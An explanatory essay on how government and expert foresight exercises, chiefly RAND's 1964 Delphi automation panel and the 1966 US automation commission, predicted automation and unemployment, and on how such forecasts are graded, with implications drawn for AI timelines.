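# How well government and corporate foresight predicted automation, and what that implies for AI timelines

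## How foresight exercises work and how they are graded

A foresight exercise is an institution's organised attempt to describe future technology or its effects, usually to guide policy or investment. Governments, armed forces and companies have run them since the 1960s, and automation was an early subject. Experts predicted when automatic translation would arrive, when robots would do service work and when computers would take over management decisions. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so researchers can now compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is relevant to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, because institutions still make these forecasts by polling experts, convening committees, writing scenarios and extending trends.

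A forecast about automation can be wrong about whether a machine arrives, when it arrives, or how it affects employment. A machine that was expected to cause mass layoffs may arrive fifteen years late, or it may arrive on schedule and leave employment much as it was. Being right about one of these three questions is weak evidence of being right about the others.

### Four methods and what they produce

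In a Delphi survey, researchers send experts a questionnaire, summarise the replies without revealing who gave which answer, send the summary back and ask everyone to answer again. Staff at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, devised the procedure around 1950. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) explain in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that anonymity shields unpopular opinions and lets people change their minds without losing face. They consider two or three rounds enough for most purposes, because further rounds drive participants away and can push dissenters into agreeing just to finish.

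A foresight exercise usually produces a median date for a question about technology. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, the first well-known public Delphi, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked each expert to spread probabilities over a series of future periods, then worked out the year by which that expert gave the event a 50 percent chance. The median is the middle one of these years, and the quartiles cut off the earliest and latest quarter. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

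An expert panel is a committee that meets, argues and issues a consensus statement that all or most members can sign. Gordon and Helmer preferred questionnaires because a persuasive speaker, a famous name or a visible majority can sway a meeting. Health researchers also use "expert panel" for a hybrid method in which specialists rate a list of items, meet to discuss it and then rate it again.

A scenario is a story about one possible future, usually one of several and usually without a probability. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the Government Office for Science, describes a common method for British officials. They pick two large uncertainties, consider two outcomes for each, and describe the four worlds that result from combining them. In the guide's example, Britain either leads or follows in innovation, and nations are either open or closed. Officials then check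 how a policy would fare in each world.

Trend extrapolation produces a curve by extending a measured past trend. If a country has 1,000 industrial robots and the number has been growing by 7 percent a year, the forecast for *t* years ahead is 1,000 × 1.07^*t*, or about 1,970 robots after ten years and 3,870 after twenty. The method assumes that the system will keep working as before, and *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) warns that this makes such models less reliable over longer periods.

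### Ten forecasts, three grades

Graders use three main measures. The realization rate is the share of forecast developments that they judge to have happened, fully or partly, by the time of grading. Timing error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so a positive number means the development came late. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

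A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a 1990 Delphi survey produced median dates for ten developments, and a grader checks them at the end of 2020.

| Development | Forecast year | Actual year | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1995 | 2004 | +9 |
| B | 1996 | 2010 | +14 |
| C | 1998 | 1997 | −1 |
| D | 2000 | 2013 | +13 |
| E | 2000 | 2016 | +16 |
| F | 2002 | 2018 | +16 |
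| G | 2005 | 2019 | +14 |
| H | 2003 | not yet | none |
| I | 2005 | not yet | none |
| J | 2008 | not yet | none |

Seven of the ten predicted events happened, a realization rate of 70 percent. Those seven came 11.6 years late on average, and only C arrived by its date. A grader at the end of 2010, when all ten dates had passed, would have reported 30 percent. The rate rose over the following decade only because the same forecasts had more time to come true.

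The average delay is also too low because it excludes H, I and J, which have no actual year. Counting their delay only up to 2020 raises the average for all ten to 12.5 years, and it will keep rising.

Real studies show the same gap. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) graded 435 forecasts from 16 documents for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. After removing outliers, she had 58 forecasts from expert surveys and could compute a timing error for only 19. Those 19 events happened about six years earlier than forecast, on average. Only 10 of the 58 forecasts were successful by her test, though the average timing error alone would make the experts look merely pessimistic.

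Checking calibration requires probabilities, and a median date implies one. If a median date of 1995 means the experts saw an even chance of the event happening by then, and their judgement is sound, about half of a large set of such events should happen by their median dates. In the invented survey, only one of the ten did, when five would be expected. Ten independent coin tosses produce one head or none about 1 percent of the time (11 chances in 1,024). But technologies in one field often depend on the same missing component, so ten forecasts from one survey are weaker evidence than ten independent tosses.

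Forecasts can be well calibrated and still give dates too inaccurate to plan around. If five of ten events come twenty years earlier than forecast and the other five come twenty years later, half come early, as good calibration requires, and the average error is zero. Mullins therefore also reports the size of each error regardless of its direction.

### Why the experts' spread is not a probability interval

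The quartiles in the weather forecast above, 1972 and 1988, measure how much the experts disagreed about the year by which the event had an even chance of happening. They don't measure how uncertain each expert was, so they don't imply a 50 percent chance that the event falls between those years. If twenty experts all answer 2040, the spread is zero, yet each still sees a 50 percent chance that the event comes later than 2040 or never.

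Gordon and Helmer collected figures on both how unsure each expert was and how much the experts disagreed. They asked some of their panels for the year by which an event had an even chance of happening and the year by which the expert was 90 percent confident it would have happened. The second date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the first, so an event with an even chance of happening within ten years would have a 90 percent date eighteen years away. The spread between experts was, on average, about as wide as the wait until the median date.

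The spread of answers also depends on procedure. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths of the original. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that most of the narrowing in RAND's experiments came between the first and second rounds, after participants had seen one another's answers. Seeing those answers may or may not have taught them anything about the future.

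A better approach is to ask every expert for a full range of probabilities and combine them, but the ranges still tend to be too narrow. Brown's *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting* (1973) scored such answers against the facts and found that the truth tended to fall in the tails, where respondents had put little probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same overconfidence in a twenty-year study of 284 experts on political and economic questions. Experts who called themselves 80 or 90 percent sure were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time, according to The Washington Times (2012).

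### What counts as arriving, and what counts as skill

A capability date is the year a machine can first do a task, while an adoption date is the year its use becomes widespread, which can be decades later. Mullins illustrates the difference with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 counts as realized, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then counts as a failure.

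Old surveys often fail to separate the date a technology first works from the date it is adopted. The difference matters for forecasts about jobs because a machine replaces workers only once it is used outside the laboratory. Gordon and Helmer told their science panel to date a gradual development from the time its effect on society would "no longer be negligible", so each expert had to decide what counted as negligible. They later conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date when the change would be gradual.

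Even a precise and correct forecast may show no skill if anyone could have made it, as with a forecast that computers will be faster in ten years. Graders therefore compare forecasts with a naive baseline, a simple rule such as "the last ten years' growth continues". The experts Tetlock studied were less accurate than simple extrapolation.

Nobody recorded a baseline for most old technology forecasts, so graders have to construct one. Mullins used random guessing. She assumed that an event was equally likely to occur in any of 59 years and calculated the chance that it would fall within her window, which allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length either way. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so a twenty-year forecast has a 13-year window and a 13/59, or 22 percent, chance of success. The average chance for forecasts of one to 36 years is 21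 percent. If she had allowed an error of 50 percent, it would have been 33 percent.

Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the study, did not find this baseline convincing. Random dates are a low bar, because a planner without a forecast would not choose dates at random. A forecast that beats them contains some information, but a planner needs to know whether it was more accurate than extrapolating the existing trend.

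### How scores rise without better forecasts

Vague wording is the most common source of generous marks. One forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that "wide" could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and that the date the forecast came true shifts by decades depending on which is chosen. Mullins tried to limit the problem with fixed rules. She read "several" as four to ten, "soon" as within five years and "significant" as more than 15 percent. She treated "likely" and "will" as the same claim and left out anything that "could" happen. The rules make grading consistent but discard what little the forecasters had said about their confidence. Even with these rules, about four in ten of the forecasts she graded needed moderate or heavy interpretation, and she could not settle 43 percent of the forecasts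 that had looked gradable at the start.

The choice of grader matters too. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines graded 107 forecasts for 2025 from a 1997 book he had helped write. He graded them in 2009, using categories that included "on track" and "needs a boost". One forecast was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66 percent of its 1990 level. Hines rated it on track, although he wrote that "if present trends continue, this will not happen by 2025".

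Forecasters can also be critical of their own work. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey. The forecasts had proved over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project. Using new judges is a cleaner design. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) had a new group of clinicians assess medical forecasts from 2001.

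Partial credit can also raise the realization rate. If a solar cell was forecast to reach 40 percent efficiency by 2005 and reached 36, Mullins records the forecast as partly realized. That is a reasonable description, but many graders add partly realized forecasts to fully realized ones and publish the total. In the invented survey, a grader who finds a prototype of H and a pilot scheme for I can raise the realization rate from 70 to 90 percent, even though the evidence on timing is the same.

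The same study can look accurate or inaccurate depending on how its forecasts are graded. RAND wrote in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) that many of the 1964 study's predictions came true, citing the artificial organs that now keep people alive. Mullins, who also required the date to be right, judged 11 of the 61 forecasts she graded from that study correct.

### Should anyone grade foresight?

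Many practitioners would object to grading foresight on its accuracy. Hines reports that when clients ask futurists how their predictions turned out, the futurists quickly reply that they do not make predictions, then try to move the conversation away from accuracy. The British civil service's Government Analysis Function similarly states in *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* that these methods "do not aim to predict the future". Gordon and Helmer had already defined forecasting as mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one.

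Foresight exercises often aim to make a plan robust, and a policy that works in four different futures is useful even if none of them occurs. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* goes further and recommends using computers to test decisions against a vast range of plausible futures. The Government Office for Science adds that the discussion that produces a scenario is often as important as the written result.

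A forecast can also defeat itself. If experts warn of mass unemployment and a government acts on the warning, the forecast may turn out wrong because of that action. Gordon and Helmer answered this objection algebraically. If *f*(*x*) is the chance of the event once forecasters have announced a probability *x*, a forecast is consistent when *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*, so that announcing a higher probability prompts stronger action. Announcing 80 percent makes the actual chance 32 percent, but announcing 50 percent makes it 50 percent, so 50 percent is the consistent forecast. Forecasters who allow for the reaction to their forecasts can therefore still be judged on their accuracy, although in practice nobody knows the function.

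The case against grading is strongest for scenarios, but they still contain statements that can be checked. Almost a third of the forecasts Mullins graded came from scenario and gaming exercises. A grader can also check whether events fell within the range the scenarios covered, if that range was narrow enough to exclude some outcomes. It is harder to establish whether the exercise improved any decision, as the Government Office for Science admits.

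The defence hardly applies to a Delphi survey that gives a median date. Gordon and Helmer justified theirs by arguing that beliefs about the next fifty years already shape public plans, so planners may as well have the experts' beliefs in systematic form. It is fair to score dates meant for planning, but sponsors have seldom done so. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the people who ran even the most prominent long-range exercises, or their funders, ever went back to score them, so the experts had little to lose by being wrong.

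## RAND's 1964 expert survey on automation

Gordon and Helmer's study for RAND included a panel on automation, and all but the most distant of the dates that panel predicted have now passed. The study ran from June 1963 to January 1964 and had separate panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five were on RAND's staff, seven were RAND consultants, and 40 were outsiders, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Engineers and physical scientists made up 37 of the 82. Only 12 were economists, although the automation panel had to judge unemployment as well as machines.

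Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 replies per round. The automation panel returned ten replies in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation figures imply that 26 people took part in it at some point, but only four answered all four questionnaires, and 11 answered just one. The final dates come from the 19 people who replied in the fourth round, at least four of whom had skipped the third. In a later handbook chapter, *The Delphi Method* (2016), Gordon warns that a panel's results do not predict what even another Delphi panel would answer.

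### One forecast through the rounds

The forecast closest to today's AI timelines began as a suggestion that computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". In the second questionnaire, panel members had to assign probabilities to this happening in each of a series of future periods. They disagreed widely, and at least a quarter of them in effect answered "never".

Gordon and Helmer suspected that the wording was part of the trouble, so in the third questionnaire they asked instead when a machine would exist that "comprehends standard IQ tests" and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also passed on dissenting opinions, including an argument that the machine would come within 20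 years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

The panel had not agreed on its original question, only on a narrower one that left out everything about intelligence that an IQ test does not measure. Gordon and Helmer presented the item as an example of what clearer wording could achieve, and it is a fair one, since a score above 150 is much easier to check than significance. But the panel's 1990 date was a forecast for the narrower question, not for machines overtaking people.

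The last round also made the forecast worse. General-purpose AI models first came close to meeting the full definition in the mid-2020s, about 35 years after the median date. That is at the edge of the third round's range and about 25 years after the end of the final one. The panel had narrowed its range from 40 years to 16 with no new evidence about computers except what its members told one another.

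The automation panel's estimates converged less than those of the other panels. For questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the final quartile range was typically 73 percent of the original in automation, compared with 60 to 63 percent in science, space and weapons.

### The panel's dates

The final list has 25 items, 24 of them with a median date. The panel expected air traffic control to track every aircraft by 1974. Automation of office work and services would displace 25 percent of the workforce at the time of the survey by 1975. An automatic translator would produce correct grammar in 1978, and automatic decision-making "at management level", for industry and national planning, would be widespread in 1979. Robots would collect refuse, inspect sewers and work as "household slaves" by 1988. A direct link between brain and computer would extend human intelligence by 2010. By 2024, international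 agreements would use the wealth from automation to guarantee the world's population certain economic minimums.

Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of median date, so an item whose date isn't known must fall between the nearest known dates before and after it. This puts automated searching of legal information between 1975 and 1978, automated rapid transit in 1978 or 1979, and automated interpretation of medical symptoms between 1979 and 1988. Automated highways and car autopilots fall between 1990 and 2010.

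The experts expected the typical item in about 20 years, and their dates clustered between 1975 and 1984. Some of the medians were very uncertain. The quartiles for the link between brain and computer, for example, were 1985 and 2600. One objection to automatic medical diagnosis still sounds sensible: some symptoms are hard to put into a form a computer can use, and bacteria and viruses adapt, so the rules would need constant revision.

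### How late were they?

A chart compares the panel's predicted dates with actual arrival years for 11 of the 24 dated items. By its figures, one item arrived on time and the median delay was 17 years, which nearly doubles the wait for a panel that typically looked 20 years ahead. That delay may be unreliable as a correction factor for AI timelines, because the chart is unsigned and leaves the other 13 items blank. If every blank meant "not yet", more than half the items would still be outstanding, and the median delay for all 24 would be impossible to calculate.

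Several of the arrival years are debatable, so the grading needs an independent check. The table has new grades for nine items as of late 2026, with one date for the first working version of any kind and another for widespread use of what the panel described.

| Forecast | Panel's median date | First use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | 1975 | no | no |
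| Automated legal search | 1975–78 | 1973 | 1980s |
| Translator with correct grammar | 1978 | 1994 | about 2016 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1978–79 | 1968 | not yet |
| Robots for refuse, housework and sewers | 1988 | 2002 | not yet |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2012 | mid-2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020 | not yet |
| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 | not yet | not yet |
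| International guarantee of economic minima | 2024 | not yet | not yet |

Legal search is the panel's clearest success. The American company Mead Data Central began selling Lexis in 1973, two to five years earlier than the panel predicted. It let lawyers with a terminal search the full text of statutes and judgments. The item did not require widespread use, so dating it from the 1980s, when computer search became routine in American law firms, applies a stricter test than the panel set.

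The forecast for automated rapid transit came true ten years early if trains with an operator count as automated. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, while an operator closed the doors and pressed the start buttons. If "automated" means that trains need no staff on board, the forecast was four or five years late, since the metro in Lille, France, met that standard when it opened in 1983. Trains on most of the world's metro lines still carry a driver or an attendant.

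Translation has the widest range of possible arrival dates. According to the timeline in Wired (2000), the Systran program was translating messages for free in some CompuServe chat forums in 1994, and AltaVista's Babel Fish brought it to the web in 1997. By those dates, the panel's forecast was 16 or 19 years too early. But the panel had asked for correct grammar, which these services often failed to produce, so the chart uses 2015. Fluent sentences became normal after Google moved its free translator to neural networks in 2016.

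A stricter grader could require machines to match professional human translators. The forecasting website Metaculus (2017) asked when they would do so on a measure of accuracy, in *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"*. The question resolved as 2 October 2018, two months after it had closed and 40 years after the panel's date. The panel's forecast was too early, but the site's 160 forecasters were too late, with a median of January 2021 and a lower quartile of August 2019.

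The RAND panel's forecast can also be judged far more generously. A Canadian system called METEO began translating weather bulletins from English into French in 1977, a year before the panel's date. It worked well because the bulletins used a small vocabulary and a few fixed sentence patterns. Yet in 1966 an official American panel had seen no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Both judgements are defensible, because one concerns weather bulletins and the other text in general.

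The chart leaves household robots and automatic driving blank, though other graders have counted both as having arrived. Scientific American (2014) credited Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 with foreseeing "single-duty household robots" and self-driving cars. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner on sale since 2002, fits Asimov's description, but it is a poor match for the RAND item, which included household slaves and refuse collection. Gordon and Helmer may have doubted the item themselves, since they also mentioned household robots in their sketch of the year 2100.

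In 2014, driverless cars were still only being prototyped and tested. The American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Similar taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but most cars still need a driver, and no country has a national system of automated highways.

The IQ item was partly achieved in 2012, when researchers at the University of Gothenburg announced a program that scored 150 on number sequences, one type of IQ test question. The program could not read a test printed in English, but models of the mid-2020s can read one and interpret its diagrams. The exact year a model first deserved a score above 150 is uncertain, partly because only about one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual scale, so test makers have few people to calibrate against. The models may also have been trained on published test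 questions.

### First use or widespread use?

Judged by first use, six of the nine forecasts have come true, two of them on time. The median delay for those six is 12 to 15 years, depending on where the date for highways and autopilots falls within its range. If METEO is counted instead of the CompuServe service, the median drops to about five or six years. Judged by widespread use, only three of the nine have come true, all of them late. The median delay for all nine cannot yet be calculated by this measure, because six have not come true.

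The automation panel, like the science panel, was told to date a gradual development from the point where its effect stopped being negligible. That point comes after the first machine and before general use, so most of the correct dates should lie between the two columns. Seventeen years is a reasonable figure for the developments that did arrive, but it depends too heavily on a few choices to support a precise correction, and it leaves out the forecasts that were most wrong.

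Some items cannot be graded even with this rule. The panel forecast automatic decision-making for industry and national planning. Computers were already scheduling production in oil refineries in 1964, which could generously be counted as the industrial part, but no government has automated national planning. The panel also forecast newspapers sent to the home by facsimile and printed there. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* had broadcast such a newspaper by radio in 1938, so first use came about 25 years before the forecast. Widespread use never came, because people read the news on screens instead. Whether this forecast counts as a success depends on whether the grader requires a newspaper printed at home or only news delivered there electronically.

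### How RAND and Gordon remembered it

RAND judged the forecasts much more generously in its own 2020 retrospective. It counts automated translators, along with "grammar assistants", among the predictions that came true, but does not mention that the panel had forecast the translators for 1978. It also notes that "robotics have eliminated some jobs", whereas the panel had predicted that a quarter of the workforce would be displaced within about 11 years. Similarly, for the forecast of international agreements on a basic income for the world's population, RAND cites a few national experiments and emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, though it concedes that a worldwide income has not arrived.

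RAND's retelling of the survey attributes two of the stranger forecasts to individuals, the breeding of intelligent animals for menial work to "one expert" and the control of gravity to "one panelist". The whole science panel had voted on both, and each had received a median date, although at least a quarter of the panel thought it might never happen. Treating these forecasts as one person's eccentricity removes some of the panel's worst misses from its record.

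Gordon also reviewed the study, in a review he calls "cursory", and listed 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses. Only one of the 18, automated translation, appears in the automation panel's final list, and the science panel had forecast that too. Gordon did not include the forecasts about robots, office workers or IQ tests. We can therefore learn almost nothing from his 13 out of 18 about how well the study predicted automation.

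Gordon's wording is also looser than the original. Gordon changes "reliable weather forecasts" to "more reliable" ones and drops the requirement that the translator produce correct grammar. None of this is dishonest in a short summary that gives no dates and claims no precision, but it shows how an undated list of hits can make the study look much more accurate than Mullins's score does.

### Unemployment and the panel's remedies

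The automation panel considered social effects as well as machines. In the second questionnaire, RAND noted that some industries had recently raised their productivity while cutting staff, and asked whether the drive towards automation was likely to cause revolutionary social upheavals. It then asked how to reduce the impact of the unemployment that automation would produce. The wording assumed that this unemployment would occur, so a panel member who doubted it had to object to the question.

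Economists at the time disagreed about whether automation was the main cause of unemployment. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes two camps. "Expansionists" blamed weak demand, which a government could cure by spending more or cutting taxes. "Structuralists" mainly blamed automation, which called for retraining and help for particular places. Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, began between the two camps and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs disappeared.

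RAND's panel was close to the structuralists from the start. Almost all its members considered unemployment caused by automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most of the others thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. Gordon and Helmer also printed a comment from a respondent who rejected the premise: "There is no relation between level of technology and level of employment."

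Panel members proposed ten remedies and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and the chance that governments would adopt it. They rated creating new types of employment highest for effectiveness and desirability, but nobody explained how to do it. They rated retraining the unemployed most likely to be adopted, a safe prediction because Congress had already passed a retraining law in 1962. The panel thought moderately well of aid to poor regions and of two compulsory years of education after high school. It was neutral on the desirability of large public works programmes and of lowering the retirement age by five years.

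A law to protect household and service jobs from automation came last. The panel considered it undesirable, unlikely and almost useless. Yet Gordon and Helmer suggested in their own commentary that services might "have to be protected from automation". They also went well beyond their panel in imagining an economy that needed only the ablest people to run it and left most of the population "economically useless".

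Gordon and Helmer reported a high correlation between the ratings for desirability, effectiveness and probability, but did not pursue it. The panel may have expected governments to choose well, but it seems more likely that they predicted what they wanted. A 20 percent cut in the working week is a partial exception, because the panel was lukewarm about it but still gave it a moderate to high chance. The standard American week is still 40 hours, and the age for a full state pension has risen from 65 to 67 instead of falling.

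The forecast about office work failed more plainly than any of the forecasts about machines. The panel expected a quarter of the workforce to be displaced by 1975, but American employment grew from about 69 million in 1964 to 86 million in 1975, and the number of clerical workers rose by several million. Unemployment did reach 8.5 percent in 1975, but during a recession that followed a jump in oil prices. The panel's defenders could say that "displacement" includes people who moved to other jobs, and that offices have since lost most of their typists and filing clerks. But those losses took decades, and computers were entering offices throughout the years when clerical employment grew.

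## The US automation commission of 1966

RAND assumed in its questionnaire that automation would cause unemployment. Seven months after the survey ended, Congress set up an expert panel, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, to find out whether it would. The commission had a year to assess how new technology would affect jobs over the next decade. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), made claims that anyone can now check and that contradicted a well-publicised forecast from 1964.

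### Why Congress asked, and whom

Unemployment was about 3 percent when the Korean War ended in 1953. It rose in each recession after that, and each recovery left it higher than the last. It reached 7.1 percent in May 1961. That year, as the economics blog Conversable Economist recounts, *TIME* reported that many labour experts blamed automation, and President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining. Unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent by August 1964, when President Johnson signed the law creating the commission, but the worry about automation remained.

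Only two of the fourteen members were economists: the chairman, Howard Bowen, and Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth. Daniel Bell was a sociologist and Benjamin Aaron a specialist in labour law. Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes led trade unions. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Whitney Young led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

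The members met for two days a month from January 1965. They commissioned studies from outside experts and asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to project the jobs of 1975. They negotiated a report that all of them could sign, and put their remaining disagreements in signed comments. The three union leaders and two other members complained that the report lacked urgency. Two of the businessmen thought it said too little about the benefits of technology. In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused the commission of seeking agreement above all else, and of leaving out the hardest questions to get it.

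### What the commission predicted

The commission used output per hour of work to measure the pace of technical change. In the private economy, this had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Excluding farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent. The commission saw no "sharp break" in technical progress and thought one unlikely within ten years. It did not expect productivity in the whole economy, including government, to grow much faster than its post-war rate of 2.8 percent a year.

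The commission also considered how long inventions take to affect the economy. In one of its studies, Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the typical time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations and also found an average of about 14 years. It then took another one to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. But he saw little sign that innovations were spreading faster than before. The commission concluded that almost any discovery likely to affect the economy by 1976 was already on its way to market. Its forecasters could therefore study existing machines instead of guessing at new ones. According to The American Interest, a survey of the 36 largest industries found 16 unlikely to see any automation within the decade.

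The argument about unemployment rested on simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more and more people want work, output has to grow fast enough to cover both, less any fall in working hours:

required output growth = productivity growth + labour force growth − decline in hours

The commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while hours per worker fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have prevented unemployment from rising. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that faster growth would not have raised productivity too, as booms usually do.

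The commission therefore sided with the expansionists, who blamed high unemployment on weak demand. Its best-known phrase was "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It acknowledged that machines put particular people out of work. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 percent in seven years, and the number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. But it argued that technology helped determine who lost a job, while demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

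### The rival forecast

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) had sent Johnson a very different forecast that March. Its 35 members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed with most of the forecast. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee thought cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour.

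The committee noted that productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and it expected even faster growth "from now on". It calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". If cybernation spread through services, as many experts expected, it predicted that private jobs would not grow significantly in the coming years. The committee said that a permanent jobless class was already forming and that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official figure. Because it believed jobs could no longer distribute income, it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

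The committee treated the effects of the business cycle as a lasting trend. From 1961 to 1963 the American economy was recovering from a recession, and productivity normally rises quickly during a recovery. The period the committee chose for counting jobs included two recessions.

The commission rejected the committee's forecast but accepted some of its remedy. It proposed 500,000 public jobs for people who could not find other work, and asked Congress to study a minimum income for poor families. So a government could have shared the commission's view of automation and still adopted a policy much like the committee's.

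### The forecasts against 1975

| | Committee, 1964 | Commission, 1966 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | above 3.5% a year | about 2.8% a year | just over 2% a year, 1965–75 |
| Unemployment | high, and ever harder to reduce | depends on demand; 3% assumed for 1975 | 3.4% in late 1968, 8.5% in 1975 |
| Employment | almost no new private jobs | 18.3 million more jobs, 1964–75 | about 16.5 million more |

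The committee was wrong about both productivity and jobs. Private employers added more than 13 million jobs between 1964 and 1975. The committee was right that some men were giving up on work, since the share of men in the labour force fell from 81 to 78 percent. But so many women took jobs that the overall share rose.

The commission came closer on productivity, although it too expected more growth than there was. It thought growth might accelerate moderately in the longer run, but growth slowed sharply after 1973.

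The oil-price recession explains the 8.5 percent unemployment of 1975 better than the committee's view of automation does. If machines had been replacing workers faster than the economy could absorb them, productivity growth should have surged, but it had slowed. The recession also fits the commission's view that demand determines total employment.

But the commission was much too confident about the remedy. It told the BLS to assume that neither the public nor officials would tolerate another period of weak demand. Bell said that full employment was "no problem" for a government willing to use its powers over taxes and spending. The New York Review of Books objected in 1966 that nobody knew how to keep such a policy from raising wages and prices instead of employment. By 1974, when inflation was 11 percent, this had become the central problem of economic policy. The commission also wrote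 that any future rise in unemployment would be "the fault of public policy", a claim that is hard to refute because a critic can always name a policy that might have worked.

### How good were the job projections?

The BLS projections are the most precise part of the commission's work. They described the occupational mix of 1975 well:

| Share of employment | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
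|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Blue-collar | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| Service | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farm | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Extending the trend from 1947 to 1964 in a straight line would have predicted the sizes of the two largest groups slightly better than the commission did. White-collar workers were 35 percent of the total in 1947, and this method gives about 50 percent for 1975. It gives about 33 percent for blue-collar workers. The commission's projections were accurate mainly because the post-war trends continued, as it had expected. Getting that right was still useful when others were predicting a revolution.

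Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, evaluated the projections in more detail, though he headed the BLS office that made them and so was not a disinterested judge. He found that the projection of total employment was 3.2 percent too high. The number of professional and technical workers grew by 73 percent between 1960 and 1975, exactly as projected. Clerical employment grew by 57 percent, against a projected 51, during a period in which RAND's panel expected automation to eliminate office jobs. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the projections, which were published in 1966, when part of the growth since 1960 had already happened.

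The projections were less reliable for individual occupations. Of the 76 that Rosenthal could check, 64 moved in the projected direction, but the average error in the number of workers was about 21 percent. Of the other 12, 11 shrank when the BLS had expected them to grow. Most of these 11 occupations were small, and the BLS had expected only slight growth in six of them. Even so, a forecast of automation most needs to identify the occupations that will shrink.

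The commission's largest error about factory work was in the same direction. It expected the number of "operatives", mostly semi-skilled workers who run machines and drive vehicles, to grow by nearly two million between 1964 and 1975, but there were about 12.9 million in both years. The recession explains some of the shortfall, since factories had cut jobs heavily.

The total was also accurate partly because the projection underestimated both the labour force and unemployment, and these errors offset each other. A projection of 88.7 million jobs with 3 percent unemployment implies a labour force of about 91 million, but the actual figure was nearly 94 million. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, traced most of a similar shortfall in the BLS's projections for 1980 to its underestimate of how many women would work. If unemployment had been 3 percent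 in 1975, there would have been about 91 million jobs, and the projection would have been too low instead of too high.

### Sound reasoning and good timing

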